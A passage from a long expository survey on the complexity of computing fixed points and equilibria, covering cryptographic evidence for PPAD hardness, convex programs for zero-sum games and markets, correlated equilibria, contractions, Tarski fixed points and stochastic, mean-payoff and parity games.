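| 2026 | the short integer solution problem is hard |

*SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption* (Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) proved the result about the Diffie–Hellman problem, which underlies many older encryption methods. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for repeated squaring. Choudhuri's 2026 result uses another problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and does not rely on public-key encryption. The result about bilinear groups no longer counts as evidence because it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted with a machine-checked proof.

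Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, point out that all the results in this line of work apply even to UEOPL, a subclass of CLS meant for problems with unique solutions. The same assumptions therefore make it hard to find stationary points to high precision.

In November 2026, Fleming and colleagues proved PPAD hard using a random function instead of these assumptions. In their model, everyone can look up values of the same random function, and the hard instances are built from it. A solver that looks up only polynomially many values has a negligible chance of success, however much it computes. Almost every random function works, whereas Hirsch and his co-authors needed a carefully chosen map. Fleming and colleagues also proved that polynomially many values are enough to solve UEOPL problems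 in this model, although the computation may still be slow. Nobody has replaced the random function with a specific hash function under standard assumptions, and hardness for black boxes does not generally carry over to circuits that a solver can read.

### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still stand

LWE and the short integer solution problem are both lattice problems, and an AI system has recently made progress against lattice cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal Claude model. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* describes them as a new theoretical route to breaking two forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer, so it is not evidence of a fast algorithm for ordinary computers. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) reports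 that current US standards still hold. Repeated squaring was already vulnerable to quantum computers, because a large one could factor N.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also found other weaknesses, but they have not published them or named the algorithms. US agencies announced on 2 December that the discoveries affect some cryptography in use but pose no immediate, widespread threat, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The main standards are built on lattices, so the unpublished findings probably do not affect LWE. They could affect the Diffie–Hellman problem or repeated squaring, which belong to older cryptography. As of 5 December, *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) found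 no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

Even a practical attack would not necessarily remove the evidence that PPAD is hard. An attack that breaks today's keys may still take time that grows exponentially with key length, and then the results that assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists would survive. If someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring or the Diffie–Hellman problem, the results that rely only on lattice problems would remain.

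## Equilibria that convexity makes easy

The evidence for hardness concerns fixed-point problems in general. The equilibria of zero-sum games and several kinds of market are also fixed points, but polynomial-time algorithms can find them because they form a convex set described by a linear or convex program.

In most games the equilibria do not form a convex set. In the stag hunt described earlier, both hunters choosing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the hare. At the midpoint of these two equilibria, each hunter chooses the stag with probability 1/2. A hunter then expects 4 from the stag and 1 from the hare, and would do better by always choosing the stag, so the midpoint is not an equilibrium.

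The variational inequality shows why convexity helps. Its solutions are the points x* with ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K. Suppose that F is monotone, which means that ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y. Adding the two inequalities gives

⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K.

This condition is linear in x*, so calculating F at a point x rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary through x. On a line, repeated halving finds a fixed point because the sign at the midpoint shows which half to keep. Monotonicity also shows which half to keep in many dimensions. The ellipsoid method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions, calculates F at its centre, discards the half that F rules out, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The number of cuts is polynomial in the dimension and the number of digits of accuracy.

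If F is also continuous, any x* that satisfies the second inequality for every x solves the first. The solutions are then exactly the points that no cut removes, so they form a convex set.

### Zero-sum games as linear programs

In a zero-sum game, the column player pays the row player Aᵢⱼ when they choose row i and column j. F is monotone here because the two players' terms cancel in the inner product ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩.

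John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 leads to a more direct method. It is the statement that

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

On the left, the row player commits to a mixed strategy x and the column player replies with whatever hurts her most. For a fixed x, her payoff is linear in y, so some pure column is a worst reply. Her best guarantee is therefore the solution of a linear program:

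maximise v subject to Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, with xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

The column player likewise looks for the smallest w with Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ w for every row i. By the minimax theorem, the largest v equals the smallest w. If the players use optimal strategies x and y, the row player gets at least v, because x guarantees it, and at most w, because y prevents more. She therefore gets exactly v, and neither player can gain by deviating.

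For example, let the row player's payoffs be:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 |

If the row player plays Top with probability p, she expects 3p against Left and 2 − p against Right. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2, where both are 1.5. The column player can limit her expected payoff to 1.5 on either row by choosing Left with probability 1/4.

Every optimal x forms an equilibrium with every optimal y, so an average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs, known since 1979, find an exact equilibrium.

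### How many queries an approximate solution takes

With a million actions per player, the payoff table has 10¹² entries, and solving the linear program exactly is impractical. Large-scale methods use the table only through matrix-vector products. Each query takes mixed strategies x and y and returns Ay and Aᵀx, the expected payoffs of every action against the opponent's current mix.

For two decades the best methods needed about 1/ε queries to reach an error of ε. In 2025 an algorithm lowered this to about ε^(−8/9), and Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) lowered it to about ε^(−2/3) in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching an error of one in a million takes a million queries under the first bound, about 215,000 under the second and 10,000 under the third.

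The new algorithm solves a sequence of easier games, each with a penalty for moving far from the current strategies. A query that brings the algorithm no closer to solving the current game must reveal something new about A, and this can happen only a limited number of times. The algorithm uses fewer queries, but Karmarkar and colleagues do not prove that its total running time is lower.

No deterministic algorithm can do much better when the table is large. Kornowski and Shamir (2024) proved a lower bound that matches ε^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*. Smaller tables never need more than n queries if one player has only n actions, because n queries reveal the whole table, as Tsuchiya (2026) points out in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*.

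Players in a zero-sum game can approximate an equilibrium by learning through repeated play. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned over all the rounds by playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight. After T rounds, the players' average strategies form an approximate equilibrium whose error is at most the sum of their regrets divided by T. These averages can converge even when the strategies themselves keep cycling, as in matching pennies.

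The learning rule optimistic Hedge gives more weight to actions that have done well and counts the latest round twice. In an N × N game, its average strategies after T rounds have an error of order (log N)/T. Tsuchiya proved that no deterministic learning rule improves on this rate in the worst case once T is at least log₂ N. This bound does not apply to the algorithm of Karmarkar and colleagues, because only the pair of strategies it finally returns has to be accurate.

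All these methods rely on a payoff that is linear in each player's own strategy. The general min-max problem, where the objective need not be convex in the minimiser's variables or concave in the maximiser's, is PPAD-hard.

### Prices from a convex program

In a linear Fisher market, buyer i has a budget Bᵢ and gets vᵢⱼ units of utility from each unit of good j. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found in 1959 that the equilibrium maximises a single concave function. With one unit of each good, their program is

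maximise Σᵢ Bᵢ ln uᵢ, where uᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ,
subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every good j, and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Prices do not appear in the program. They are the multipliers pⱼ of the supply constraints in the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) writes out. Each pⱼ measures how fast the objective would rise if there were slightly more of good j. The conditions are that a good with a positive price sells out, and that

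vᵢⱼ / pⱼ ≤ uᵢ / Bᵢ, with equality whenever buyer i gets some of good j.

So buyers get only the goods that give them the most utility per unit of money. They also spend their whole budgets, because multiplying the equality pⱼ = Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ by xᵢⱼ and summing over the goods gives buyer i's spending on the left and Bᵢ on the right.

Suppose the budgets are 2 and 1, the first buyer values the goods at 3 and 1, and the second values both at 1. The program gives good 1 to the first buyer and good 2 to the second, so the utilities are 3 and 1. The multipliers are p₁ = 2 × 3/3 = 2 and p₂ = 1 × 1/1 = 1. At these prices the first buyer gets 1.5 units of utility per unit of money from good 1 and 1 from good 2. The second buyer gets 0.5 from good 1 and 1 from good 2. Each buyer spends their whole budget on the good that gives them more utility per unit of money, and both goods sell out. Moving a tenth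 of good 1 to the second buyer would lower the objective from 2.20 to 2.08.

According to *Matching Markets* (2021), the program implies that equilibrium prices and utilities are unique, that the equilibrium allocations form a convex set with flat faces, and that rational inputs give rational prices of moderate length.

The equilibrium prices also minimise a convex function, which *New Convex Programs for Fisher's Market Model and its Generalizations* (2016) derives from the same program. It can be written as

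φ(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ + Σᵢ Bᵢ ln maxⱼ(vᵢⱼ/pⱼ).

Where demand is unique, the slope of φ in pⱼ is the supply of good j minus the demand for it. Tâtonnement, Walras's word for raising the prices of goods in excess demand and lowering those of goods in excess supply, is therefore gradient descent on φ. *Tatonnement Beyond Gross Substitutes* proves that continuous price adjustment converges in every market whose excess demand is minus the gradient of a convex function. When buyers have linear utilities, demand jumps from one good to another as a price ratio crosses a threshold, so steps of a fixed size can keep overshooting. Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, showed that prices still come within a small distance of equilibrium, with the distance depending on the step size.

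The program works for any concave utilities that double when the bundle doubles. The hard Fisher markets, where buyers have separable piecewise-linear utilities, lack this property, so the budget calculation fails. In the earlier example, a buyer's utility per kilo of rice falls from 2 to 1 after the first half-kilo. If she wants only rice and receives one kilo, her utility is 1.5 but its slope is 1. At the price given by the multiplier, the kilo costs her Bᵢ × 1/1.5, or two-thirds of her budget, so she has money left and the multipliers are not equilibrium prices.

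### Gross substitutes

In an exchange economy, budgets depend on prices, so the weights in the Eisenberg–Gale objective are unknown in advance. Instead of that program, one can rely on the condition that goods are weak gross substitutes, meaning that raising some prices never lowers the demand for a good whose price has not changed. Garg, Husić and Végh (2019), in *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands*, list as examples linear utilities, traders who spend fixed shares of their income on each good, and utilities with constant elasticity of substitution for ρ between 0 and 1.

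Under this condition, the good that is most overpriced relative to equilibrium is never in short supply. If this is good j, we can scale the equilibrium prices p* so that good j has the same price in p* as it does now. Every other price in p* is then at least as high as its current level, so moving to p* does not lower the demand for good j. Since good j is not in short supply at p*, it is not in short supply at current prices either.

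A stronger fact guarantees convergence. If raising a price strictly increases the demand for the other goods, then

p*·z(p) > 0 at all prices p that are not an equilibrium.

Suppose each price changes continuously at a rate equal to the good's excess demand. The squared distance |p − p*|² then changes at the rate 2(p − p*)·z(p), which equals −2p*·z(p) by Walras's law. This rate is negative, so the prices get closer to p* at every moment. Since F = −z in the variational inequality for markets, the negative rate is the cutting condition again, and it holds here even when F is not monotone.

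The two-trader market used earlier to illustrate the price map has gross substitutes and equilibrium prices of (0.4, 0.6). At equal prices the excess demands are −0.25 and 0.25, so p*·z(p) = 0.05. When we measured its goods in smaller units, applying the map repeatedly made prices swing more and more widely, but only because the steps were too long. Codenotti, McCune and Varadarajan proved in *Market Equilibrium via the Excess Demand Function* that a simple step-by-step version of price adjustment reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

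The inequality fails in the hard exchange markets. For the two traders who want goods in the proportions 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, equal prices p* = (1, 1) are an equilibrium. Doubling the price of good 1 gives an excess demand of 0.057 for good 1 and −0.114 for good 2, so p*·z(p) = −0.057. Raising the price of good 1 alone reduced demand for good 2, which gross substitutes would rule out. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an economy of such fixed-proportion traders in which prices cycle forever.

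Gross substitutes also allow methods with less central coordination. In the auction of Garg and colleagues, prices only rise and traders outbid one another for goods. The auction works because a trader still wants the goods she already holds when the prices of other goods go up. *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (Cheung, Cole and Tao, 2025) studies Fisher markets where buyers divide their budgets again each round. A buyer who has just received xⱼ units of good j bids in proportion to xⱼ times the good's marginal utility, and buyers receive shares of each good in proportion to their bids. The prices converge, and the error of their average over T rounds shrinks like 1/T.

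Earlier work had proved convergence in the linear market whose equilibrium prices are 2 and 1. If both buyers in that market start by splitting their money evenly, the price of good 1 rises from 1.50 to 2.00, falls to 1.97 and then 1.96, and then climbs back towards 2.

### The linear program for correlated equilibria

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws each combination of actions s with probability q(s) and privately recommends sᵢ to player i. Obeying is optimal if, for every player i and every pair of actions a and b,

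Σ q(s)·(uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)) ≥ 0, summing over all s with sᵢ = a.

These conditions are linear in q, as are the conditions that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so q must also satisfy q(s) = x₁(s₁)⋯xₖ(sₖ), and this constraint is not convex.

Two drivers at a junction provide an example:

| | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
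| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other waits. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a correlated equilibrium with an average payoff of 4.5 for each driver. Linear programming finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In this equilibrium, the mediator tells both drivers to wait half the time, only the first to go a quarter of the time, and only the second to go the remaining quarter. A driver told to wait knows that the other is also waiting with probability 2/3, so waiting and going both have an expected payoff of 14/3. Overall, each driver's expected payoff is 5.25. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

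With many players, the program becomes too long to write down. A game with 100 players and two actions each has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ unknowns, even if its description is short because each payoff depends on a few neighbours. But there are only 200 obedience constraints, two per player. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used this imbalance in an algorithm called "ellipsoid against hope":

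1. The dual program has one non-negative weight for each obedience constraint, that is, for each switch from one action to another. It asks for weights under which the weighted gains from switching add up to at least 1 in every combination of actions. Such weights would prove that no correlated equilibrium exists, so there are none.
2. The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on the dual anyway. Given some weights, it treats them as the rates at which a player switches between actions, and finds a mixed strategy that this switching leaves unchanged. If all players use such strategies, the weighted gains cancel on average, so the weights are not a solution. This gives the next cut.
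3. After polynomially many cuts, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. The mixed-strategy profiles behind the cuts are then enough to rule out all weights.
4. By duality, some weighted average of these profiles is a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds it.

The second step also requires finding a fixed point, but of a linear map, so solving linear equations is enough. According to *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, the algorithm needs an efficient way to calculate expected payoffs when players randomise independently, and the number of actions per player must be polynomial in the length of the game's description.

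### When players have too many strategies

The last requirement fails when a player chooses a route through a network, a plan for a card game, or a point of a cube. The correlated equilibria still form a convex set, but the unknowns and the possible deviations are both too numerous to list. The October 2026 hardness result for polytope games, mentioned earlier, applies here.

The proof uses a weaker notion than a fixed point. A fixed set of a map f is a finite, non-empty set S such that

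S ⊆ conv f(S),

where conv f(S), the convex hull, consists of all weighted averages of the points f(x) with x in S. A fixed point is a fixed set with one member. The corners of a square also form a fixed set under a quarter turn, although only the centre stays where it is.

Fixed sets arise from the imitation game described earlier, where the payoffs are −|x − y|² and −|y − f(x)|². When the first player receives the recommendation x, their best response is the average of y given x, so x must equal that average. Similarly, each recommended y must equal the average of f(x) given y. Every recommended x is therefore a weighted average of values of f at recommended points, so these points form a fixed set.

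Rough fixed sets are easy to find. Applying f repeatedly from any starting point gives a sequence in which every point except the first is the image of the one before it. With T points, the average error is therefore at most about 1/T, even if the sequence never approaches a fixed point. The problem can be hard only if the required error is smaller than about 1/T, where T is the largest number of points allowed.

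To recover a fixed point from an accurate fixed set, the proof first slows the map down. Let

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

which has the same fixed points as f but moves each point only a fraction α of the way. Suppose that k points form a cycle of f_α. Each step is short, so for small α all the points are close together. If f does not change abruptly, the displacements f(x) − x are nearly equal. They add up to zero around the cycle, so each must be almost zero.

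One slow map is not enough for general fixed sets, because the weights in the averages can change with α. For example, let f double every number's distance from 1/2, with results cut off at 0 and 1. The set {0.4, 0.6} is a fixed set, since its images are 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.4 = ¾ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.7, with 0.6 following by symmetry. With α = 0.1 the images are 0.39 and 0.61, and the same set still works if the weight on the other point's image drops from 1/4 to 1/22, so the points need not be any closer to 1/2.

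The proof therefore combines several copies of f, each with a different α, into a single map in more dimensions. A fixed set of this combined map must use the same weights in every copy. In the example, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 at α = 0.1 would halve the distance between the two images, while f_α can increase the distance between the points by at most 10 per cent. The two points must therefore coincide at a fixed point.

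In general, as α shrinks with the weights held fixed, each point becomes a weighted average of the points. The furthest point in any direction can be such an average only if the points being averaged are equally far out. If the weights link all the points, the points must therefore merge; otherwise, the argument applies to a linked subset. The average displacement is still zero, so the points merge at a fixed point. An entropy argument about the weights shows that, for K points, a number of copies proportional to log K is enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the several-scales argument.

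It follows that, for every constant C, there is a constant c such that finding a fixed set of at most d^C points with error d^(−c) is PPAD-hard in d dimensions. Finding correlated equilibria in two-player games on a cube with quadratic payoffs is also PPAD-hard under the same limits on accuracy and size. An algorithm that can only query payoffs needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d, even if it is randomised. This query bound does not rely on any unproved assumption.

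For games on explicitly listed polytopes, where each payoff is linear in each player's own strategy, hardness holds unconditionally at exponentially small error. At an error of one over a polynomial, hardness follows from PCP for PPAD. For any constant error ε, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that take polynomial time, though the number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/ε.

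The problem becomes easy again if the only allowed deviations replace a recommended strategy x with a linear function of x. Polynomial-time algorithms can then find an equilibrium, because the fixed points of a linear function are easy to compute. The complexity of finding an unrestricted correlated equilibrium to high accuracy remains open for extensive-form games, where players move in turn and may have hidden information, as in poker.

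## Contracting and monotone maps

Contracting maps bring points closer together, and monotone maps preserve an order among them. Both lack the convexity of zero-sum games, but their fixed points still seem easier to find than Nash equilibria. Some well-known games played on graphs have both properties, and researchers found much faster algorithms for these games in 2026.

### Contractions

Let |x − y| be the largest difference between x and y in any coordinate. A map f from the cube [0,1]ᵏ to itself is a contraction if, for some λ < 1,

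|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ λ·|x − y| for all x and y.

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction f has exactly one fixed point x*, and that applying f repeatedly converges to x* from any starting point. Each step multiplies the distance to x* by at most λ, so getting within ε takes at most about ln(1/ε)/ln(1/λ) steps. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 20 steps if λ = 1/2 and 1,375 steps if λ = 0.99. If λ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, the bound is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, and each extra bit in the description of λ can double it.

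Chen, Li and Yannakakis gave an algorithm in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024) that needs far fewer evaluations of f, on the order of k²·log(1/ε), whatever λ is. They later reduced k² to k, so 100 coordinates and an accuracy of ten decimal places require a few thousand evaluations, up to a constant factor. The algorithm keeps a region X that contains x* and evaluates f at a point c in each round. Since f is a contraction, x* is closer to f(c) than to c. The algorithm can therefore discard every point for which no point on the ray from c through f(c) is closer than c. Any region X has a central point c for which this removes at least half of X, whichever way f moves c.

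This count excludes the work of choosing c. The proof that a central point exists applies Brouwer's theorem to another map, which depends on X, so every round involves a new fixed-point problem. The original algorithm solved it by brute force, which can take (1/ε)ᵏ steps, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in the example.

Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026), in *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions*, found a faster way to choose c, with a running time exponential only in the number of coordinates. They then divided the k coordinates into about √k blocks of √k each, so that choosing c involves only √k coordinates at a time. Each evaluation for one block requires solving the remaining blocks, so the numbers of evaluations multiply, but the total time is still only (log 1/ε)^O(√k·log k).

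Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) introduced the method for combining blocks in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*. The answers to different queries must all be values of a single nonexpansive map, meaning one that never moves points further apart. This is always possible when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, because if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a point. They also noticed that the auxiliary map for choosing c is nonexpansive, so older algorithms can find its fixed points.

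In October 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reduced the running time for finding an approximate fixed point to quasi-polynomial, (log 1/ε)^O(log² k). The algorithm keeps a cube that contains x*. In each round, it moves one of the two opposite faces in each coordinate inwards by an eighth of the side length, so an accuracy of ten decimal places takes 173 rounds. To avoid moving a face past x*, it solves two problems with half as many coordinates each. This shows the right direction only if x* is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm repeats it for many shifted boxes and combines the results by majority vote.

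Polynomial-time algorithms for ordinary Euclidean distance have existed for decades, but Feodorov and Haslebacher note that the problem is CLS-complete if the distance function is part of the input.

### Paths with a unique end

A contraction has only one fixed point, and the class UEOPL, short for "unique end of potential line", covers problems with this kind of uniqueness. Its defining problem takes the same input as END-OF-POTENTIAL-LINE, a graph in which a number called the potential rises along every path. It also accepts as a solution any two vertices v and w that have the same potential, or for which w's potential lies between those of v and v's successor. Such vertices cannot be on the same path, so the graph must have more than one. If no such pair exists, there is a single path with a single end. *Unique Sink Orientations of Grids is in Unique End of Potential Line* (2022) defines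 UEOPL as all problems that reduce to this one. Accepting more solutions cannot make a problem harder, so UEOPL lies inside CLS.

*Unique End of Potential Line* shows that a discrete version of the contraction problem is in UEOPL. In two dimensions, the path starts at the bottom of the leftmost column of a grid and goes up until it reaches the point that the map moves neither up nor down. If the map moves this point to the right, the path continues from the bottom of the next column. It ends at the fixed point. The path never goes left, and within a column it only goes up, so a point's column and height give its potential. Each vertex also records where the path left the previous column, which prevents false paths from starting to the right of the fixed point.

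### Monotone maps

On the grid {1, …, n}ᵏ, x ≤ y means that no coordinate of x exceeds the matching coordinate of y. A map f is monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). By Alfred Tarski's 1955 theorem, every monotone map from this grid to itself has a smallest and a largest fixed point. Applying f repeatedly from (1, …, 1) finds the smallest. The first step cannot lower any coordinate, and by monotonicity neither can later steps, so the process stops after at most k(n − 1) steps. The sum of the coordinates is a potential, so the problem of finding a fixed point is in PLS. The problem is also in PPAD, and therefore in CLS.

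In the applications, n is usually exponential in the length of the input, so this process is too slow. Binary search is much faster. In one dimension, it evaluates f at the midpoint m. If f(m) ≥ m, then every y ≥ m has f(y) ≥ f(m) ≥ m, so f maps the upper half to itself and has a fixed point there by Tarski's theorem. Otherwise, the same argument applies to the lower half. About log₂ n evaluations are enough.

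In two dimensions, the search goes as follows:

1. Hold the second coordinate at its middle value. The first coordinate of f is now a monotone map on a line, so binary search finds a point p whose first coordinate f does not change.
2. If f does not lower p's second coordinate, then f(p) ≥ p. By the same argument as before, f maps the box of points above p to itself, so this box contains a fixed point. If f lowers the second coordinate, the box of points below p contains one.
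3. Repeat the search in that box, which is about half as tall.

This takes about (log₂ n)² evaluations. For n = 2⁵⁰, that is 2,500, whereas applying f repeatedly could take 2 × 10¹⁵ steps.

Each further dimension adds a factor of log n, for a total of (log n)ᵏ. Etessami, Papadimitriou, Rubinstein and Yannakakis proved that two dimensions require on the order of (log n)² evaluations, which suggested that (log n)ᵏ might be the best possible. But Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani found that (log n)² is also enough in three dimensions, and Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *The Mystery Deepens*, extended this to four dimensions.

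In October 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, largely settled the question for more dimensions. For every k ≥ 3, the number of evaluations is at most on the order of

5ᵏ·(log n)^⌈log₂ k⌉,

and at least on the order of (log n) raised to half the same exponent. In 16 dimensions, the exponent of log n falls from 16 to 4. Their algorithm repeatedly reduces a problem to smaller ones with fewer than half as many coordinates, so it collects about log₂ k factors of log n instead of k. The lower bound also holds for randomised algorithms and for maps with a unique fixed point. No algorithm that only evaluates f can therefore find a Tarski fixed point with a number of evaluations polynomial in k and log n, although this is possible for contractions.

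### Games with strategic complements

In a game with strategic complements, a player has more reason to raise her action when the others raise theirs. Suppose two shops with no costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 9, and a shop that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units. The best reply to a price of 0 is 3, to 3 is 4, and to 4 is 4. Raising one shop's price never lowers the other's best reply, so the map from each pair of prices to the pair of best replies is monotone. Its fixed points are the pure Nash equilibria.

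Starting from (0, 0), the prices move to (3, 3) and then to (4, 4), where they stay. Starting from (9, 9), they move to (5, 5) and then to (4, 4). The smallest and largest equilibria are therefore both (4, 4), so it is the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the smallest equilibrium is both hunters choosing the hare, and the largest is both choosing the stag. Tarski's theorem does not apply to matching pennies, because one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid matching.

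The same method works when each player chooses several numbers that reinforce one another, such as a price and an advertising budget. Economists call these games supermodular. If a player has several best replies, taking the largest keeps the map monotone. The paper that proved the two-dimensional lower bound also shows that finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is equivalent to finding a Tarski fixed point. To reduce the Tarski problem to a game, one can use the imitation game for f described earlier. If f is monotone, each player gains more from raising a coordinate when the other player's coordinates are higher, so the game has strategic complements.

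### Simple stochastic games

Anne Condon's simple stochastic games have both kinds of structure. A token moves along the edges of a directed graph. At some nodes player 1 chooses the next edge, at others player 2 does, and at the remaining nodes chance decides with fixed probabilities. Player 1 wins if the token reaches a winning end node, and loses if it reaches a losing one or moves forever. The value of a node is the probability that player 1 wins from there when both play optimally. For example:

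| Node | Who decides | Possible moves | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | player 1 | b or c | 2/3 |
| b | player 2 | a or d | 1/3 |
| c | fair coin | win or b | 2/3 |
| d | fair coin | a or loss | 1/3 |

The values solve a system x = F(x). At player 1's nodes, F takes the maximum of the values at the next nodes; at player 2's nodes, it takes the minimum; and at chance nodes, it takes the average. Here, x_a = max{x_b, x_c} and x_c = 1/2 + x_b/2.

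Raising one of the inputs never lowers a maximum, a minimum or an average, so F is monotone. Changing the inputs by at most δ changes each output by at most δ, so F never moves points further apart. F becomes a contraction if the game stops before each move with a small probability q, which counts as a loss for player 1. This multiplies the outputs by λ = 1 − q. If q is small enough, the game's values change so little that rounding recovers the original ones exactly.

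But q may have to be exponentially small. Suppose player 1 wins only after 50 heads in a row, and any tail sends the token back to the start. She wins with probability 1, but it takes about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ tosses on average. Unless q is far below one in 10¹⁵, the game will probably stop before she wins, so λ must be extremely close to 1.

The same game shows why a nearly fixed point is not enough. Suppose the estimated value after i heads is 2^(i − 50), the chance of completing the run without a tail. F changes each estimate by at most 2⁻⁵¹, but the estimate at the start is almost 0 and the true value is 1.

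This game is easy to solve with linear equations because no player has a choice. Yannakakis notes that games with only two of the three types of node can be solved in polynomial time. With all three, deciding whether player 1 wins with probability at least 1/2 is in both NP and coNP, because the unique fixed point of the contracting version is a short proof of either a yes or a no answer.

In Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, from 1953, both players move at the same time, so each coordinate of F is the value of a zero-sum game whose payoffs depend on x. The map is still monotone, and a positive chance of stopping makes it a contraction, but its fixed point can be irrational.

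### Mean-payoff and parity games

In a mean-payoff game, every edge has a reward and the token moves forever, since there are no end nodes. There are no chance nodes either. Player 1 tries to maximise the average reward per move, and player 2 tries to minimise it. Both players have optimal strategies that always choose the same edge at a given node, so the token ends up going round a cycle, and the value is the average reward on that cycle. Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* reduces these games to simple stochastic games and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the rewards, but not in their number of digits.

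In a parity game, edges have positive whole-number labels, and player 1 wins if the largest label that occurs infinitely often is odd. Solving these games is equivalent to checking whether a system satisfies a specification in an important logic. Replacing each odd label p with the reward nᵖ and each even label p with −nᵖ turns a parity game with n nodes into a mean-payoff game. A simple cycle has at most n edges, so its largest label determines the sign of its average reward. These rewards can be exponentially large, in which case Zwick and Paterson's algorithm is slow.

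*Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026 extended this to mean-payoff games, with or without chance nodes. For games with chance nodes and an input of length L, the running time is 2^O((log L)²). *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) had shown that these games and simple stochastic games are equivalent under polynomial-time reductions, so simple stochastic games also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Soleymani and Farina obtained the same result independently. OpenAI's algorithms use the monotonicity of F, whereas theirs uses only the fact that F never moves points further apart, so it also approximates the values of Shapley's games in quasi-polynomial time.

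In October, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) still listed a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games as a major open problem. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave one at the end of November, partly by using a construction from another OpenAI paper. By the translation above, the algorithm also solves parity games in polynomial time.

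Lu and colleagues start with games in which later rewards count for slightly less. At each stage, each player has a strategy that guarantees them some result, and the algorithm changes the strategies so that the largest gap between the two guarantees at least halves. The gap may have to shrink from large to extremely small, but its possible sizes fall into polynomially many short ranges, so the number of rounds is polynomial. The algorithm handles a chance node by replacing it with an end node of unknown value and working out that value. For a graph of size N with k chance nodes, it needs N^O(2ᵏ) operations. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but for games with many chance nodes the quasi-polynomial algorithms remain the best known.

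### What follows for PPAD

These algorithms do not give a faster way to find Nash equilibria. The games in this section reduce to problems in PPAD, but nobody has reduced a PPAD-complete problem to any of them. A general game can have many equilibria, and Nash's map for it may be neither contracting nor monotone. The polynomial-query algorithm for contractions was also a sign that faster computation might be possible, whereas general continuous maps require exponentially many evaluations and so give no such sign.

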